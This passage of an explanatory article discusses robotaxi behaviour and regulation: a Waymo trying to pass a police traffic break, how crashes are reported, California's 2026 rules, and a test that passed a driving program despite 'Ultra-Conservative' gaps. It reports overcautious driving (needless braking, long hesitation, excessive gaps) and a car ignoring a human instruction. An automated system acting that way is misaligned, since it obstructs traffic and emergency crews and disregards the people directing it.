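In the incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to get past a patrol car that was running a traffic break, weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold everyone back. A worst-case planner could see the patrol car as a vehicle with an unpredictable path, and would probably have stayed behind it because the patrol car's reachable set covers every lane. A human driver, however, stays back because the weaving is an instruction. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social behaviour, in which people wave each other through junctions and read each other's faces, and that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.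 An officer's hand signals pose the same kind of problem, because the car has to understand what a person wants it to do, which it cannot work out from a list of that person's possible movements.

### What regulators measure

The main federal measure is a count of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) notes that other companies do not. The institute found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either.

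In June 2025, the agency also raised its crash-reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. That makes comparisons easier but removes many minor collisions from the record. Low-speed rear-end collisions are among the most likely results of needless braking, so the change may make over-caution harder to detect.

California collects a yearly report of test miles and of the occasions when a safety driver took control, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that, under rules the state adopted in 2026, police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an emergency area, and the state can restrict or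 suspend the company's permit if its cars violate the order.

These rules penalise a robotaxi for being in the wrong place or breaking a traffic law, but they do not limit how long it may wait at a junction or how large a gap it may leave. The closest thing to a limit is an older law, Section 22400 of California's Vehicle Code, which forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety. A company could argue that its planner slowed down for safety. Officials in Los Angeles support a bill that would penalise robotaxis for blocking traffic or emergency crews, without requiring anyone to prove why the car hesitated.

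*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a driving test that scores competence and caution separately. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, had to follow a car that pulled away, cruised and made an emergency stop. It had no collisions in 120 runs, so it passed, even though the test rated its following gaps while cruising "Ultra-Conservative". Those gaps were between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds, far more than the usual two.
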